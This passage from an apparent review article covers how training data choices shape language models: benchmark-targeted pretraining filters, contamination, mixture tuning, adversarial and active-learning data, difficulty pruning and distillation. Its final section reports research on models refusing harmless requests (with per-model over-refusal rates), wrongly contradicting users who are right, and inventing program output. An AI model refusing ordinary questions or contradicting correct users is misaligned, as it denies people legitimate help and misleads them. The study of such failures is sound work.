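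As a shortcut, the team also tried training the classifier directly to tell benchmark examples from web pages. It was right 99.5% of the time, but training on the text it selected gave an average score of only 59.7, compared with 62.3 for BETR. BETR's classifier was right only about 76% of the time. The team suspects that the harder task makes the classifier learn more useful features. On the easier task, the classifier may have relied on a cue such as the format of an exam question, which is little help in finding web pages that teach the material.

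### What one target does to the other tests

The main experiments targeted ten common benchmarks. The team trained more than 500 models of different sizes and worked out how much computation it took to reach a given score with each dataset. Training on text chosen by strong existing filters took 1.8 to 2.8 times as much computation as training on text chosen by BETR, and training on unfiltered text took 4.7 times as much. The benefit varied by test. With one collection of text, unfiltered training took 10.4 times as much computation to match BETR on the easier ARC questions, but only 1.8 times as much on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The team suggests that matching works best when the relevant information is concentrated in particular documents, as science facts are.

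It then targeted each of the ten tests separately, using models with 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens. The table shows some results. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a description. MMLU consists of exam questions from many subjects, and TriviaQA of quiz questions.

| Target of the filter | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
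| No filter | 56.1 | 27.4 | 33.7 | 56.0 |
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 54.1 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 56.9 |
| TriviaQA | 50.4 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 58.7 |
| All ten tests | 59.9 | 48.9 | 40.4 | 62.3 |

Selecting text to match HellaSwag alone, rather than all ten tests, raised the HellaSwag score by 1.6 points but lowered the MMLU score by 20. MMLU questions have four options, and both this model and the one trained on unfiltered text scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the low score does not show that the narrow filter destroyed an ability. Models of this size can learn to answer MMLU questions from suitable data, but the text selected for HellaSwag was not suitable. The narrow filter clearly did harm on TriviaQA, where the score was less than half of that achieved with unfiltered text.

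Selecting text to match one test also raised scores on related tests. Targeting the easier ARC questions raised the score on the harder ones from 39.0 to 49.8, and the MMLU score from 27.4 to 48.1. But five of the ten selections that targeted a single test produced a lower average score than unfiltered text.

### What ten targets do to 39 other tests

Targeting all ten core tests avoids most of these trade-offs among them. To see how it affected performance beyond those ten, the team evaluated models from larger training runs, of 1.4 trillion tokens, on 39 other benchmarks. It ran the experiment on two collections of web text, DCLM-RefinedWeb and Nemotron-CC. Nemotron-CC includes 1.9 trillion tokens that a language model had rephrased.

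| Filter | DCLM-RefinedWeb: 10 core tests | DCLM-RefinedWeb: 39 others | Nemotron-CC: 10 core tests | Nemotron-CC: 39 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 44.2 | 64.9 | 45.0 |
| DCLM-Baseline (general quality) | 64.8 | 46.3 | 65.9 | 50.4 |
| BETR targeting the 39 others | 65.0 | 46.4 | 66.6 | 50.6 |
| BETR targeting the 10 core tests | 66.5 | 44.2 | 67.5 | 48.5 |

In both collections, the filter that targeted the core tests produced the highest scores on those tests. On the other 39 tests, it did worse than the general quality filter, by 2.1 points on DCLM-RefinedWeb and 1.9 on Nemotron-CC. The Apple team's comparison provides the task scores that *Benchmark Shadows* lacked, covering both targeted and untargeted tests for models that differ only in their training text.

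Compared with using no filter, targeting the core tests on DCLM-RefinedWeb raised core scores by 3.2 points and left scores on the other 39 tests unchanged. The team cites Goodhart's law, and this result would be the weak form, which does not harm the wider goal. On Nemotron-CC, the same filter also raised scores on the other tests, by 3.5 points over unfiltered text. A developer who looked only at core scores would have chosen the wrong filter for general use, but the model would have been no worse than one trained on unfiltered text.

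On DCLM-RefinedWeb, the model trained on filtered text did worse than the unfiltered one in only one of the five categories of other tests. It scored 20.8 compared with 22.5 on symbolic problem solving, which includes arithmetic, logic and algorithms. The core tests mostly cover world knowledge, common sense and language. Text that helps with symbolic problems probably has few close neighbours among the core tests' questions, so the filter would tend to discard it. The model seems to have done worse more because its training data had too little of this text than because it learned a misleading cue.

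The general quality filter may also have had an advantage, because the 39 tests come from the evaluation suite of DCLM's developers, who had used benchmark results to choose their filter's good examples. Part of the two-point gap could therefore reflect indirect tuning to some of those tests. The filter that explicitly targeted the 39 tests used all their available examples, including test items, but finished only 0.1 and 0.2 points ahead of DCLM-Baseline, too little to separate them. The team did not repeat runs at this size, but ten repeats of a smaller run gave a standard deviation of 0.24 for the core average, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of about two points on both collections.

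### Why contamination does not explain the pattern

A filter that looks for text resembling benchmark questions might find the questions themselves. To guard against this, the main experiments used only the benchmarks' training examples as targets, and the team removed passages from DCLM-RefinedWeb that overlapped with the core test items. These precautions had little effect on the scores. Targeting the training examples gave a core average of 62.3, and targeting the test items gave 62.4. If leaked test items were responsible for the gains, the filter aimed at them should have found more of them and scored clearly higher. Leaving the overlapping passages in raised the average from 62.3 to 62.5.

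The removal procedure matches runs of words, so it would miss the reworded duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found to be common. But contamination would only raise the core scores, so it would not make a model do worse on 39 other tests than a model trained on text chosen by a general quality filter.

Leaked test items could still matter for other filters. *Gaperon* (2025), the report on a family of English and French models, mixed benchmark items with ordinary web documents and ranked them all with four quality classifiers. The classifiers that gave more efficient training also tended to rank the benchmark items higher. If a filter keeps a tenth of a collection and a leaked test item survives, that item becomes ten times as common in the training data. The report suggests this explains why Olmo 2's training data is more contaminated than Olmo 1's.

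### When the choice of target hardly matters

Another group tested the effect of the target with a much simpler measure of similarity. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, compared only how often each word occurs in the training text and in a benchmark. Their measure is the cross-entropy between the two:

**distance = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)**

Here Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are w, and P(w) is the same share in the training text. A word that makes up one in 1,024 words of the training text contributes 10 bits each time it appears in the benchmark, and a word half as common contributes 11. The distance is the average number of bits per word in the benchmark.

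The group trained models on three large text collections. On each benchmark, the best score came from the collection whose word use was closest to the benchmark's. FineWeb-Edu led on science questions, but C4, the oldest of the three, beat the other two on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. A collection's general reputation for quality did not predict which benchmarks it would lead on.

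They then built a filter that keeps the 20% of documents that do most to bring the word frequencies closer to those of a chosen target. One version targeted seven tests, including HellaSwag and ARC. The other targeted three different ones: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), SocialIQA (questions about social situations) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage). On FineWeb-Edu, switching from the first target to the second replaced 55% of the selected documents. The scores come from models with 3.3 billion parameters, averaged over three runs:

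| Source of text | Target of the filter | Seven-test suite | Three-test suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM | None (random) | 62.95 | 58.42 |
| DCLM | Seven tests | 66.26 | 59.44 |
| DCLM | Three tests | 61.27 | 59.62 |
| FineWeb-Edu | None (random) | 62.80 | 52.61 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Seven tests | 64.64 | 53.91 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Three tests | 61.13 | 54.46 |

On the three-test suite, selecting text to match either suite improved scores by 1.0 to 1.9 points over random text, and the two targets differed by only 0.2 to 0.6 points. On the seven-test suite, text selected to match that suite raised the score by 1.8 to 3.3 points, while text selected to match the three-test suite lowered it by about 1.7. Targeting can therefore transfer well in one direction between two suites and badly in the other.

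Kim and colleagues connect this to a partial overlap in vocabulary between the two groups of tests, which share about 60% of their word use. The overlap is lopsided, but that does not fully explain why the choice of target mattered on only one suite. The result is evidence against the idea that the filter just finds text close to benchmarks in general, since such text should have helped on both suites whichever one was the target.

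The same group also ran BETR with the seven tests as its target. This raised the average score on those tests by 0.4 to 4.1 points in all four combinations of model size and text source. On four tests outside the target, BETR scored 3.1 to 5.2 points below random selection, while the word-frequency filter stayed within 0.9 points of random selection. Most of BETR's loss came from LAMBADA. In the Apple team's results, targeting SciQ, a science test, also lowered the LAMBADA score, from 71.2 to 57.9.

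The way a filter measures similarity can thus do harm separately from the choice of target. A third method in the comparison, the older DSIR, adds up a score for every word and word pair in a document. These scores are negative on average, so long documents tend to get lower totals and the filter favours short ones, which nobody intended. DSIR needed about 300 million documents from DCLM to fill a budget of 70 billion tokens, or roughly 230 tokens each. Kim and colleagues blame this bias for much of the method's loss on LAMBADA and its smaller gains on the targeted tests.

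Word frequencies are only part of what makes training text suit a test. BETR reduced the word-frequency distance to its target by less than 0.1 bits, while the word-frequency filter reduced it by 0.25 to 0.39 bits. Yet BETR scored slightly higher on the targeted tests in one of the four combinations. The distance also failed to predict grammar scores, as the collection with the closest word use scored worst.

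### Broader targets and looser filters

If a narrow target leaves out useful text, a broader one should help, and the results in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* support this. When BETR targeted 39 tests that did not overlap with the core ten, the model scored 65.0 on the core tests with DCLM-RefinedWeb and 66.6 with Nemotron-CC. Both scores were slightly higher than with DCLM-Baseline and about 1.7 points higher than with no filter.

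The team also varied the number of targets, adding the 39 tests gradually in two random orders. Core scores barely changed as the number rose from one to five, then improved steadily as it rose further. This happened with both orders and on both collections.

Combining several respected sources was less effective than targeting benchmarks. In the smaller experiments, the team used BETR to find web pages similar to a chosen source instead of a benchmark. Unfiltered text gave a core average of 56.0, compared with 52.3 for pages similar to GitHub code, 52.6 for arXiv research papers and 55.9 for Wikipedia. Pages similar to a set of mathematics exercises gave 60.4, close to the 60.9 from targeting the 39 tests. Six sources together gave 59.6, lower than the best two of them alone. Targeting questions and exercises may lead the filter to select explanatory text, which improves benchmark scores,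 but the experiment did not separate the effects of subject and format.

A looser filter is the other obvious way to keep more variety. The team trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of Nemotron-CC, as ranked for the core tests, and fitted a formula for the best share to keep:

**best share to keep (%) ≈ 0.00004 × C^0.25**

C is the number of basic arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training. Multiplying C by ten multiplies the best share by about 1.8. The formula gives 4% at 10^20 operations and 22% at 10^23. Of the shares the team tested at 10^20, 3% was best, and the team predicts that 30% would be best at 10^23. The team's explanation is that larger models can learn from noisier but more diverse text.

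The trend was weaker on DCLM-RefinedWeb, where the predicted best share at 10^23 operations was only 10%. The team fitted the formulas to models trained with up to about 6 × 10^21 operations, so both figures for 10^23 are extrapolations. The best share also rose more slowly when the team kept the model size fixed and trained for longer.

The team judged filter strictness only by the core tests, which the filter targeted. The experiment therefore shows that making the filter stricter eventually stops helping even on those tests. The team suggests that combining looser filters with diverse targets could remove the trade-off between specialised and general ability in large enough models, but it did not measure how strictness affected the other 39 tests.

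Another reason to filter less is that strict filters can leave too little text. Keeping the top 10% of Nemotron-CC leaves about 630 billion tokens, while developers often train production models on more than 15 trillion. They would have to repeat the filtered text many times, with the risks that Hernandez and colleagues found. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) provides some evidence that looser filters are safe. It compares standard filters, one of which keeps only 13% of the text, with looser ones, and finds that pretraining is "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text. The filter comparison used a small pool of about 670 million tokens.

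### Tuning the mixture

Developers also decide how much of each kind of text to include, such as code, mathematics and general web pages. *Domain2Vec* (2025) reviews the main methods. Some train a small proxy model to set the proportions for a larger one. Others train models on various mixtures, fit a formula that predicts performance from the proportions, and use it to find the best mixture. Choosing ten proportions gives a developer far fewer ways to fit a benchmark than choosing among billions of documents, so it should overfit less easily, though it can still favour one kind of task over another.

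*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pretraining mixture that the developers tuned mainly on coding benchmarks, with a penalty for moving far from a mixture they had designed by hand. In a trial with a 3-billion-parameter model, the tuned mixture raised the score on HumanEval+, a coding test, by 43% relative to the original mixture. Scores on two tests that the developers had not tuned for, LiveCodeBench and APTBench-4k, rose by 39% and 35%. LiveCodeBench is also a coding test, so its gain is evidence of transfer within the targeted field. Scores on several common-sense tests fell modestly, which the report attributes to the choice of objectives.

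Tuning for a broader set of benchmarks seems to avoid some of this. In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026), the tuned mixtures gave the highest average accuracy of the methods compared, both on the targeted benchmarks and on others not used in the tuning. Larger models did best with more general-knowledge text and less mathematics and code than smaller ones, so the best mixture for a small proxy may be too specialised for the final model.

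Mixing also helps when the text a developer wants is scarce. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) finds that repeating such text brings diminishing returns, but that mixing it with general text allows much more repetition before performance suffers. The general text acts as a regulariser, reducing overfitting to the repeated documents.

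## Data optimised against a particular model

Data can also be optimised against a particular model. Some methods search for examples that are difficult for one model, or that it gets wrong or predicts with low confidence. Others compute artificial examples that train one network well. The resulting data depend on that model's weaknesses or design, but people often keep datasets longer than models. A developer therefore needs to know whether the data will help a different model, and whether they help on ordinary inputs that were not selected for difficulty.

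### Questions that a model gets wrong

In adversarial data collection, a person writes a question, sees the model's answer immediately and earns a bonus if the model is wrong. This is meant to produce data with fewer cues, because writers get no bonus for questions the model can answer from a cue.

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) tested this by randomly assigning workers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool ELECTRA (both are early language models), or questions with no model to fool. All the workers drew on the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages. They earned $0.75 for writing five questions about a passage, plus $0.15 for each question that fooled the model.

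The researchers built two training sets from the questions written against BERT. One contained only questions that had fooled it, and the other was a sample of everything the group wrote. A third set contained standard questions about the same passages. Each set had the same number of questions, about 11,000. The table shows how often models trained on each set gave exactly the right answer. The adversarial test consists of questions that other researchers collected by fooling RoBERTa, another language model. The last rows average the results on 12 other question-answering datasets.

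| Test | Model trained | Questions that fooled BERT | Sample of all adversarial questions | Standard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | BERT | 11.0 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Adversarial | RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| Adversarial | ELECTRA | 13.8 | 14.8 | 11.6 |
| 12 others | BERT | 23.4 | 30.2 | 33.2 |
| 12 others | RoBERTa | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| 12 others | ELECTRA | 29.5 | 34.5 | 35.9 |

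Training on adversarial questions improved all three models' scores on the adversarial test but lowered their scores on other tests. Most of the harm came from keeping only the questions that had fooled BERT. Label errors may be part of the reason, since a question with a wrong recorded answer also counts as having fooled BERT. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions.

The bonus also led workers to ask more about BERT's weaknesses and less about other things. In evaluation sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the standard questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was good at dates, so workers asked about them less. Workers trying to fool BERT also asked more questions that needed numerical reasoning. Training RoBERTa on questions that had fooled BERT, instead of standard questions, raised its score from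 24.4 to 34.1 on DROP, a dataset that tests numerical reasoning.

Mixing in ordinary data restored nearly half of RoBERTa's lost performance. With 23,100 existing examples added to each training set, the model trained on the sample of all adversarial questions averaged 47.0 on the 12 datasets, compared with 47.7 for the model trained on standard questions. The adversarially trained model still scored higher on the adversarial test, at 24.6 compared with 16.1.

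Workers in that study faced a model that never changed. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) instead retrained the model after each of 20 rounds of data collection, so workers had to keep finding new weaknesses. The model's task was to decide whether a statement follows from a passage. In each round, workers wrote 550 statements about the same ten passages. Separate groups wrote against a fixed model or without a model. Researchers then wrote about 1,000 test statements on those passages, also without a model.

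Standard data gave the best results for the first four rounds. After 20 rounds, models trained on data collected against the updated model reached 84.4% accuracy and made 26% fewer errors than those trained on standard data. People scored 93.2%. Data collected against the fixed model also gave better results than standard data after 20 rounds, so the gain did not depend entirely on updating the model.

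These results conflict less with those of Kaushik and colleagues than they seem to, because the test statements were about the same ten passages as the training statements. On two datasets with other passages, training on any of the three kinds of data left the model's accuracy about the same as before. With about 700 statements per passage, the writers could cover much of what there is to ask about it, but this did not make the model better at the task in general. The adversarial data may have done no harm on other passages because Wallace and colleagues trained on every statement that passed checking, whether or not it had fooled the model, and had at least three workers check each label.

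The data did transfer to ALBERT, a model that had played no part in the collection. Its score rose from 69.1% to 83.1% with standard data, 84.6% with data collected against the fixed model and 85.8% with data collected against the updated one. The statements alone are a known cue to the labels, and this cue was weaker in the adversarial data. A model that saw the statements without the passages correctly guessed 75.4% of the standard labels but 69.7% of the labels in data collected against the updated model.

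### Labels for the examples a model is unsure about

Active learning starts with a small random set of labelled examples. The developer trains a model on it, has the model score a pool of unlabelled examples, and pays people to label those with the highest scores. The cycle then repeats. The most common score is the entropy of the model's prediction:

**uncertainty = −Σ P(y) ln P(y)**

P(y) is the probability the model gives to answer y. An even split between two answers scores 0.69, and a split of 99% to 1% scores 0.06.

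The computer scientist Burr Settles warned in 2009 that a dataset chosen by one type of model may be less useful for training other types later, according to *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023). Lowell, Lipton and Wallace tested this in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2018), using a linear classifier and two kinds of neural network, a CNN and an LSTM. Each model chose training examples from four text-classification datasets, and the researchers then trained every model on every selection.

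The LSTM did worse when trained on examples chosen by the other two models than on the same number of random examples in 14 of 16 comparisons, by up to 2.1 points. But even the examples it had chosen itself beat random ones in only four of eight comparisons, so changing models was not the only problem. When the task was instead to find names of people and places in text, data chosen by one model were at least as good as random data for training another in all eight comparisons.

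Transfer seems to be safer between pretrained language models. In *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) moved data between BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, using four datasets and three selection methods. They averaged each model's scores over the collection of 1,500 labels. The transferred data gave significantly worse scores than random data in 17 of 72 combinations and better scores in 40. When the researchers left the first 500 labels out of the average, the scores were worse in five combinations and better in 56.

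The selection method mattered more than the pair of models. Choosing by entropy alone made the transferred data worse in 11 of 24 combinations, compared with 2 of 24 for BADGE, which also makes the examples in each batch differ from one another. Jelenić and colleagues suggest that this is because examples a model is uncertain about tend to resemble each other, so a batch chosen by entropy covers only one part of the boundary between classes. Different models start with different parts, although the whole boundary is similar for all of them. In support of this, data transferred better when similar examples would have been selected in a similar order for both models, but the correlations between mismatch and benefit were weak (−0.11 to −0.38).

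Recent evidence is more limited. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) trains models on pairs that contrast possible actions in a task, with some actions sampled from a model. When the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 trained on pairs collected with the 8-billion version before imitating good examples, its success on unfamiliar tasks rose from 83.6% to 91.0%. The two models belong to the same family, so this is an easy test of transfer. In machine translation, *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples* (2026) found that test scores varied considerably between subsets of 500 training examples. At that size, a comparison between one chosen set and one random set could easily mislead.

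### When hard examples help

Pruning by difficulty uses a model's scores to decide which examples to discard from a labelled dataset. In the Waterbirds experiment, the result depended on how difficulty correlated with a cue. Researchers have disagreed about whether to keep the hard examples or the easy ones even when no cue is involved.

*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) addresses this with a simple mathematical model. Each input is a list of N independent, normally distributed numbers, and the true rule divides the inputs into two classes with a flat boundary. The source of the training labels and the selecting model each have their own flat boundary, which may be tilted away from the true one. An example is hard if it lies close to the selecting model's boundary. The student is a linear classifier that learns from the selected examples without seeing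 the selecting model's boundary.

The error rate is the tilt divided by 180 degrees, so a labelling boundary that is 18 degrees off mislabels 10% of the inputs. These mistakes cluster near the true boundary. At this tilt, an input 0.1 standard deviations from the true boundary has the wrong label 38% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for an input one standard deviation away. Hard examples, which give the most precise information about where the boundary runs, are therefore also the most likely to be mislabelled.

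Dohmatob and colleagues prove that, when data is plentiful, the model selecting examples is accurate and the share to keep is fixed, it is best to keep hard examples if the labels are accurate and easy ones if they are not. They also ran simulations with good and poor labels, each with a small and a large dataset. Keeping only hard examples beat keeping everything in just one of the four cases, when the labels were good and the dataset was large.

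Dohmatob (2026), in *Hard Way, The Only Way*, works out how large the benefit can be in that favourable case. The paper assumes correct labels, a selecting model whose boundary matches the true one exactly, and a student trained with squared error. With P examples and P much larger than N, the student's error rates are:

**all the data: error ≈ 0.24 × √(N/P)**

**best selection: error ≈ 0.23 × N/P**

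When each example has 100 input numbers, training on all 10,000 examples gives an error of 2.4%. The best selection keeps only about 200 examples, twice the number of inputs, and gives an error of 0.23%. These examples lie in a thin band close to the boundary but not on it. Simply keeping the hardest examples gives a slightly higher error, 0.27%, although earlier work had claimed that this simpler rule was optimal.

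Squared error helps to explain why so few examples are enough. It pushes the student's output towards exactly +1 or −1, but a linear student's output grows with distance from the boundary, so the student cannot fit near and distant examples equally well. Examples in a thin band are all about the same distance from the boundary, which removes most of this problem. Fewer than about 2N examples would not determine the boundary's direction well enough, and many more would mostly add noise. The paper associates the slower rate with losses that lack an exponential tail, such as squared error. Cross-entropy, the loss developers normally use for classification, has an exponential tail, so pruning may gain less with it.

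When examples are scarce compared with N, the best choice is the easiest 54%, provided that the selecting model is accurate. This changes little in practice, since with 100 times as many input numbers as examples the error is still about 47%. In the paper's simulations with an inaccurate selecting model, it was best to keep everything. The two papers' results for classification are:

| Training labels | Amount of data | Selecting model | Best examples to keep |
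|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Plentiful | Accurate | The hardest |
| Flawed | Plentiful | Accurate | The easiest, for a given share kept |
| Correct | Scarce | Accurate | The easier half or so |
| Correct | Scarce | Inaccurate | All |

Dohmatob finds that keeping all the data is best when the student predicts a number instead of a class and the labels come from the true rule with only random noise.

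The theorem about the 2N hardest examples assumes that the model selecting them already classifies perfectly. A developer who had such a model would need the student only for some other reason, such as cost. The data also contain no misleading cue. Keeping only a thin band of examples sets w(x) to zero almost everywhere, but this does no harm because the same flat boundary separates the classes everywhere and the student can represent it. If the true boundary curved outside the band, the selected examples would not show the curve. Real networks learn curved boundaries, and Dohmatob and colleagues leave nonlinear models to future work.

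They did test the idea on ImageNet, using a model trained on part of the dataset both to label images and to decide which ones were hard. Keeping the easy examples worked better when that model had been trained on 160,000 images, but when it had been trained on 1.2 million, keeping the hard ones worked better and came close to training on the true labels. This fits the theory, but the larger training set improved both the labels and the model selecting the examples, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

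The same paper applies the theory to language models trained on worked solutions to mathematics problems, with less success. On the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, a model trained on 1,000 selected examples scored 56.7%, compared with 53.3% for the full pool of 59,000. In a separate set of results on the hardest AIME questions, scores rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million. The paper attributes the difference to the base model, which it describes as a good source of labels for most questions but a poor one for the hardest.

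However, the 2024 competition had 30 questions, so the smaller set's advantage is one question. The results also come from several projects with different training data. As the paper notes, a stronger model wrote the solutions in the projects that used small selected sets, so the base model did not write the labels.

### Examples computed for one network

Dataset distillation computes training examples instead of selecting them. The developer starts with a few images per class and treats every pixel as an adjustable parameter. In the basic method, an inner loop trains a network on these images, and an outer loop measures how well the training worked and adjusts the pixels by gradient descent. After many repetitions, the resulting artificial images can train a network much better than the same number of ordinary ones.

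Because the calculation takes a lot of computing power, developers usually run it with a small, simple network. According to *DIVER* (2026), the pixels then tend to pick up patterns that particularly suit that network. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) therefore treats transfer to other architectures as a key requirement, because successful transfer suggests that the images carry information about the task rather than the network.

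Images distilled with older methods often give much lower accuracy when used to train a different network. *Hyperbolic Dataset Distillation* (2025) compares several of these methods on CIFAR-10, with ten artificial images for each of the ten classes. DSA, which makes the images produce similar gradients to real ones, gave 52.1% accuracy on ConvNet, the usual network for distillation, but 35.9% on both AlexNet and ResNet-18. DM, which matches only the average features of real images, dropped less, from 48.9% on ConvNet to 41.2% on ResNet-18. Matching gradients may tie the images more closely to one network. Part of each drop could also come from the difficulty of training a larger network on 100 images of any kind, but the comparison does not include a random set of real images, which would show how much.

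Newer methods transfer better. *Diffusion Models as Dataset Distillation Priors* (2025) uses an image-generating model to keep the artificial images realistic. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, training on 50 of its images per class gave 50.3% accuracy on ResNet-18, 53.6% on ResNet-50 and 54.7% on ResNet-101. Accuracy rose with network size instead of falling, but the full dataset gave about 62% on all three. These figures use soft labels, which give a probability for every class instead of a single answer and so pass on more information than the images alone. *Difficulty-Aware Statistical Matching for Dataset Distillation* (2026) also reports good results on a small transformer, a different kind of network from the ResNets used in most of these tests.

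## Unintended cues in fine-tuning datasets

Fine-tuning data usually consists of separate datasets, each built to instil one behaviour. One might contain programming exercises, another refusals of harmful requests, and a third corrections of users' mistakes. The model trains on all of them together and has to infer from each prompt which behaviour to use. If the programming exercises happen to use unusually formal English, formal English becomes a cue for writing code, even if every exercise and answer is sound.

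In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) named the problem after these chunks of data and post-training, which is all the training that follows pretraining. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, whether 5 + 8 = 13, and it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. The model had the sum right, but something about the question triggered it to correct the user.

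Learning unintended cues from fine-tuning data is a form of shortcut learning that is hard to prevent. Every picture in an image dataset has a correct label, but a fine-tuning dataset shows that a behaviour should occur and rarely shows when it should not. For example, a dataset that teaches a model to correct users' mistakes may include no users who were right.

### Searching for misplaced behaviour

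Murray and colleagues built a tool called SURF to find such failures. It only needs to send prompts to a model and read the answers, so it works on commercial models whose training data is secret. The user describes a failure in words, such as contradicting someone who is right, and the tool repeats four steps:

1. Draw up to five attributes from a long list. An attribute is a short description of a prompt, such as "The query is in Russian".
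2. Have a language model write a prompt that fits all of them. A round usually produces 360 prompts.
3. Send the prompts to the model under test, and have another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the failure.
4. Save the highest-scoring prompts and make their attributes more likely to come up in the next round.

The last step gives each attribute a weight:

**weight of an attribute = sum of the scores of the saved prompts that used it**

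An attribute that appears in three saved prompts with scores of 90, 80 and 70 has a weight of 240. It is four times as likely to come up again as one that appears in a single prompt with a score of 60.

Murray and colleagues ran the search on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and measured what share of the 75 final outputs of each search really showed the failure. For refusals of harmless requests, the share was 100% for Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and a small version of Grok 4.1, but 13% for Gemini 3 and 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. For unwarranted contradiction, it ranged from 9% for Opus 4.5 to 52% for Haiku 4.5.

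These percentages do not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. A search usually consists of 15 parallel runs of 5 to 15 rounds each, so the 75 outputs are the worst from roughly 27,000 to 81,000 prompts. The percentages also compare the models unevenly, because the attributes came from the training prompts of Tülu 3, an open model that the researchers also tested.

The failures were repeatable. The team reworded each of the top 45 prompts from several searches in 20 ways and collected 100 answers to every version. In most of these tests, the models still failed tens of per cent of the time, only slightly less often than with the original wording. Adding the long set of standing instructions that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models greatly reduced the failures but did not eliminate them.

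Small changes in wording sometimes had a large effect. The team asked Haiku 4.5 whether 2 + 5 = 7 in dozens of wordings, 20 times each. It rejected the sum every time the question began "Is it correct that" and never when it began "Is it true that". Nobody outside Anthropic can check which training examples are responsible.

### Tracing a behaviour to its data

The team therefore turned to Tülu 3, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that the research institute Ai2 fine-tuned on about 940,000 public examples. Their second tool, TURF, starts from a faulty answer and looks for the feature of the prompt that triggered it.

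The tool's first stage has to run only once. A language model lists ten attributes of each training prompt and ten of each training answer. The tool then sorts the prompt attributes into 25,000 groups by meaning, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as the same attribute.

For each faulty answer, one language model then describes the answer without being told what was wrong with it, and a second picks the three attributes most responsible for the failure. The task is split between two models because a single model that knew the fault tended just to restate it. For each of these attributes, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar answer attributes in the training data and looks up the prompts for those answers. The suspected cue is the attribute of the failing prompt whose group occurs most often among those prompts.

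SURF found that Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used elaborate language. TURF matched the code-heavy answers with training examples, and 831 of the 1,000 matched examples had prompts with very formal vocabulary.

That count is only suggestive, because it shows how many code-heavy answers had formal prompts, while the strength of the cue depends on how many formal prompts had code-heavy answers. A feature that is common throughout the data could also get a high count for almost any behaviour. A word search provides better evidence here. "Elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. A model that treats the word as a sign that the user wants code would usually be right on its training data.

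A model can pick up an unintended cue from very few examples. Only 220 of Tülu 3's training prompts teach the model that Ai2 created it, but it sometimes said that Ai2 had created other companies' models too. In several training examples, the assistant declines to give technical details of the iPhone 13, and the finished model refused a range of ordinary questions about that phone. The developers presumably wanted the model to protect confidential information, but the phone's name was an easier pattern to learn.

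### Cues that lower test scores

Some cues make a model worse at tasks it can do. One mathematics dataset makes up 6.8% of Tülu 3's fine-tuning data. LaTeX, a code for typesetting formulas, appears in 23% of that dataset's prompts but only 0.07% of those in the other mathematics datasets, and 65% of its answers use sympy, a Python library for algebra. LaTeX in a prompt may therefore lead Tülu 3 to imitate these answers. Because Tülu 3 cannot run Python, it can then invent the program's output.

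To test whether LaTeX was a cue for Tülu 3 to use sympy and invent its output, Murray and colleagues added LaTeX formatting to existing mathematics questions without changing their content. The model's use of sympy rose by 50%, and its accuracy fell because the invented output was often wrong. The behaviour persisted after Ai2 used reinforcement learning to improve the model's mathematics, even though that training rewards correct answers.

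Tülu 3's data includes exercises in extracting facts from a passage. These use phrases such as "You will be shown" and a heading for the context, and they usually call for a very short answer. A second experiment rewrote 1,500 logical reasoning questions from the benchmark BIG-Bench in this style. Tülu 3's answers were then 70% shorter on average, often a single word without any working, and its accuracy fell by 14%. The same change made little difference to the length or accuracy of answers from Qwen2, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

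The comparison with Qwen2 shows that the restyled questions were not simply harder. But it does not establish which of Tülu 3's datasets caused the drop, because the two models differ in all their training and the team did not retrain Tülu 3 without the extraction exercises. A benchmark score therefore partly measures whether the test's formatting suits the model. A developer who used the plain version would overestimate how well Tülu 3 reasons on the same questions in another format.

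Neither larger model size nor later training reliably stopped models from following these cues. Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same data. All three had learned every cue that the researchers compared across sizes, though the smallest usually followed them most consistently. Later training strengthened the effect of some cues and weakened that of others, in ways the researchers could not predict.

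### Removing or balancing the examples

The evidence so far links features of the data to the model's behaviour but does not prove that those features caused it. To test whether they did, Murray and colleagues retrained models on altered data.

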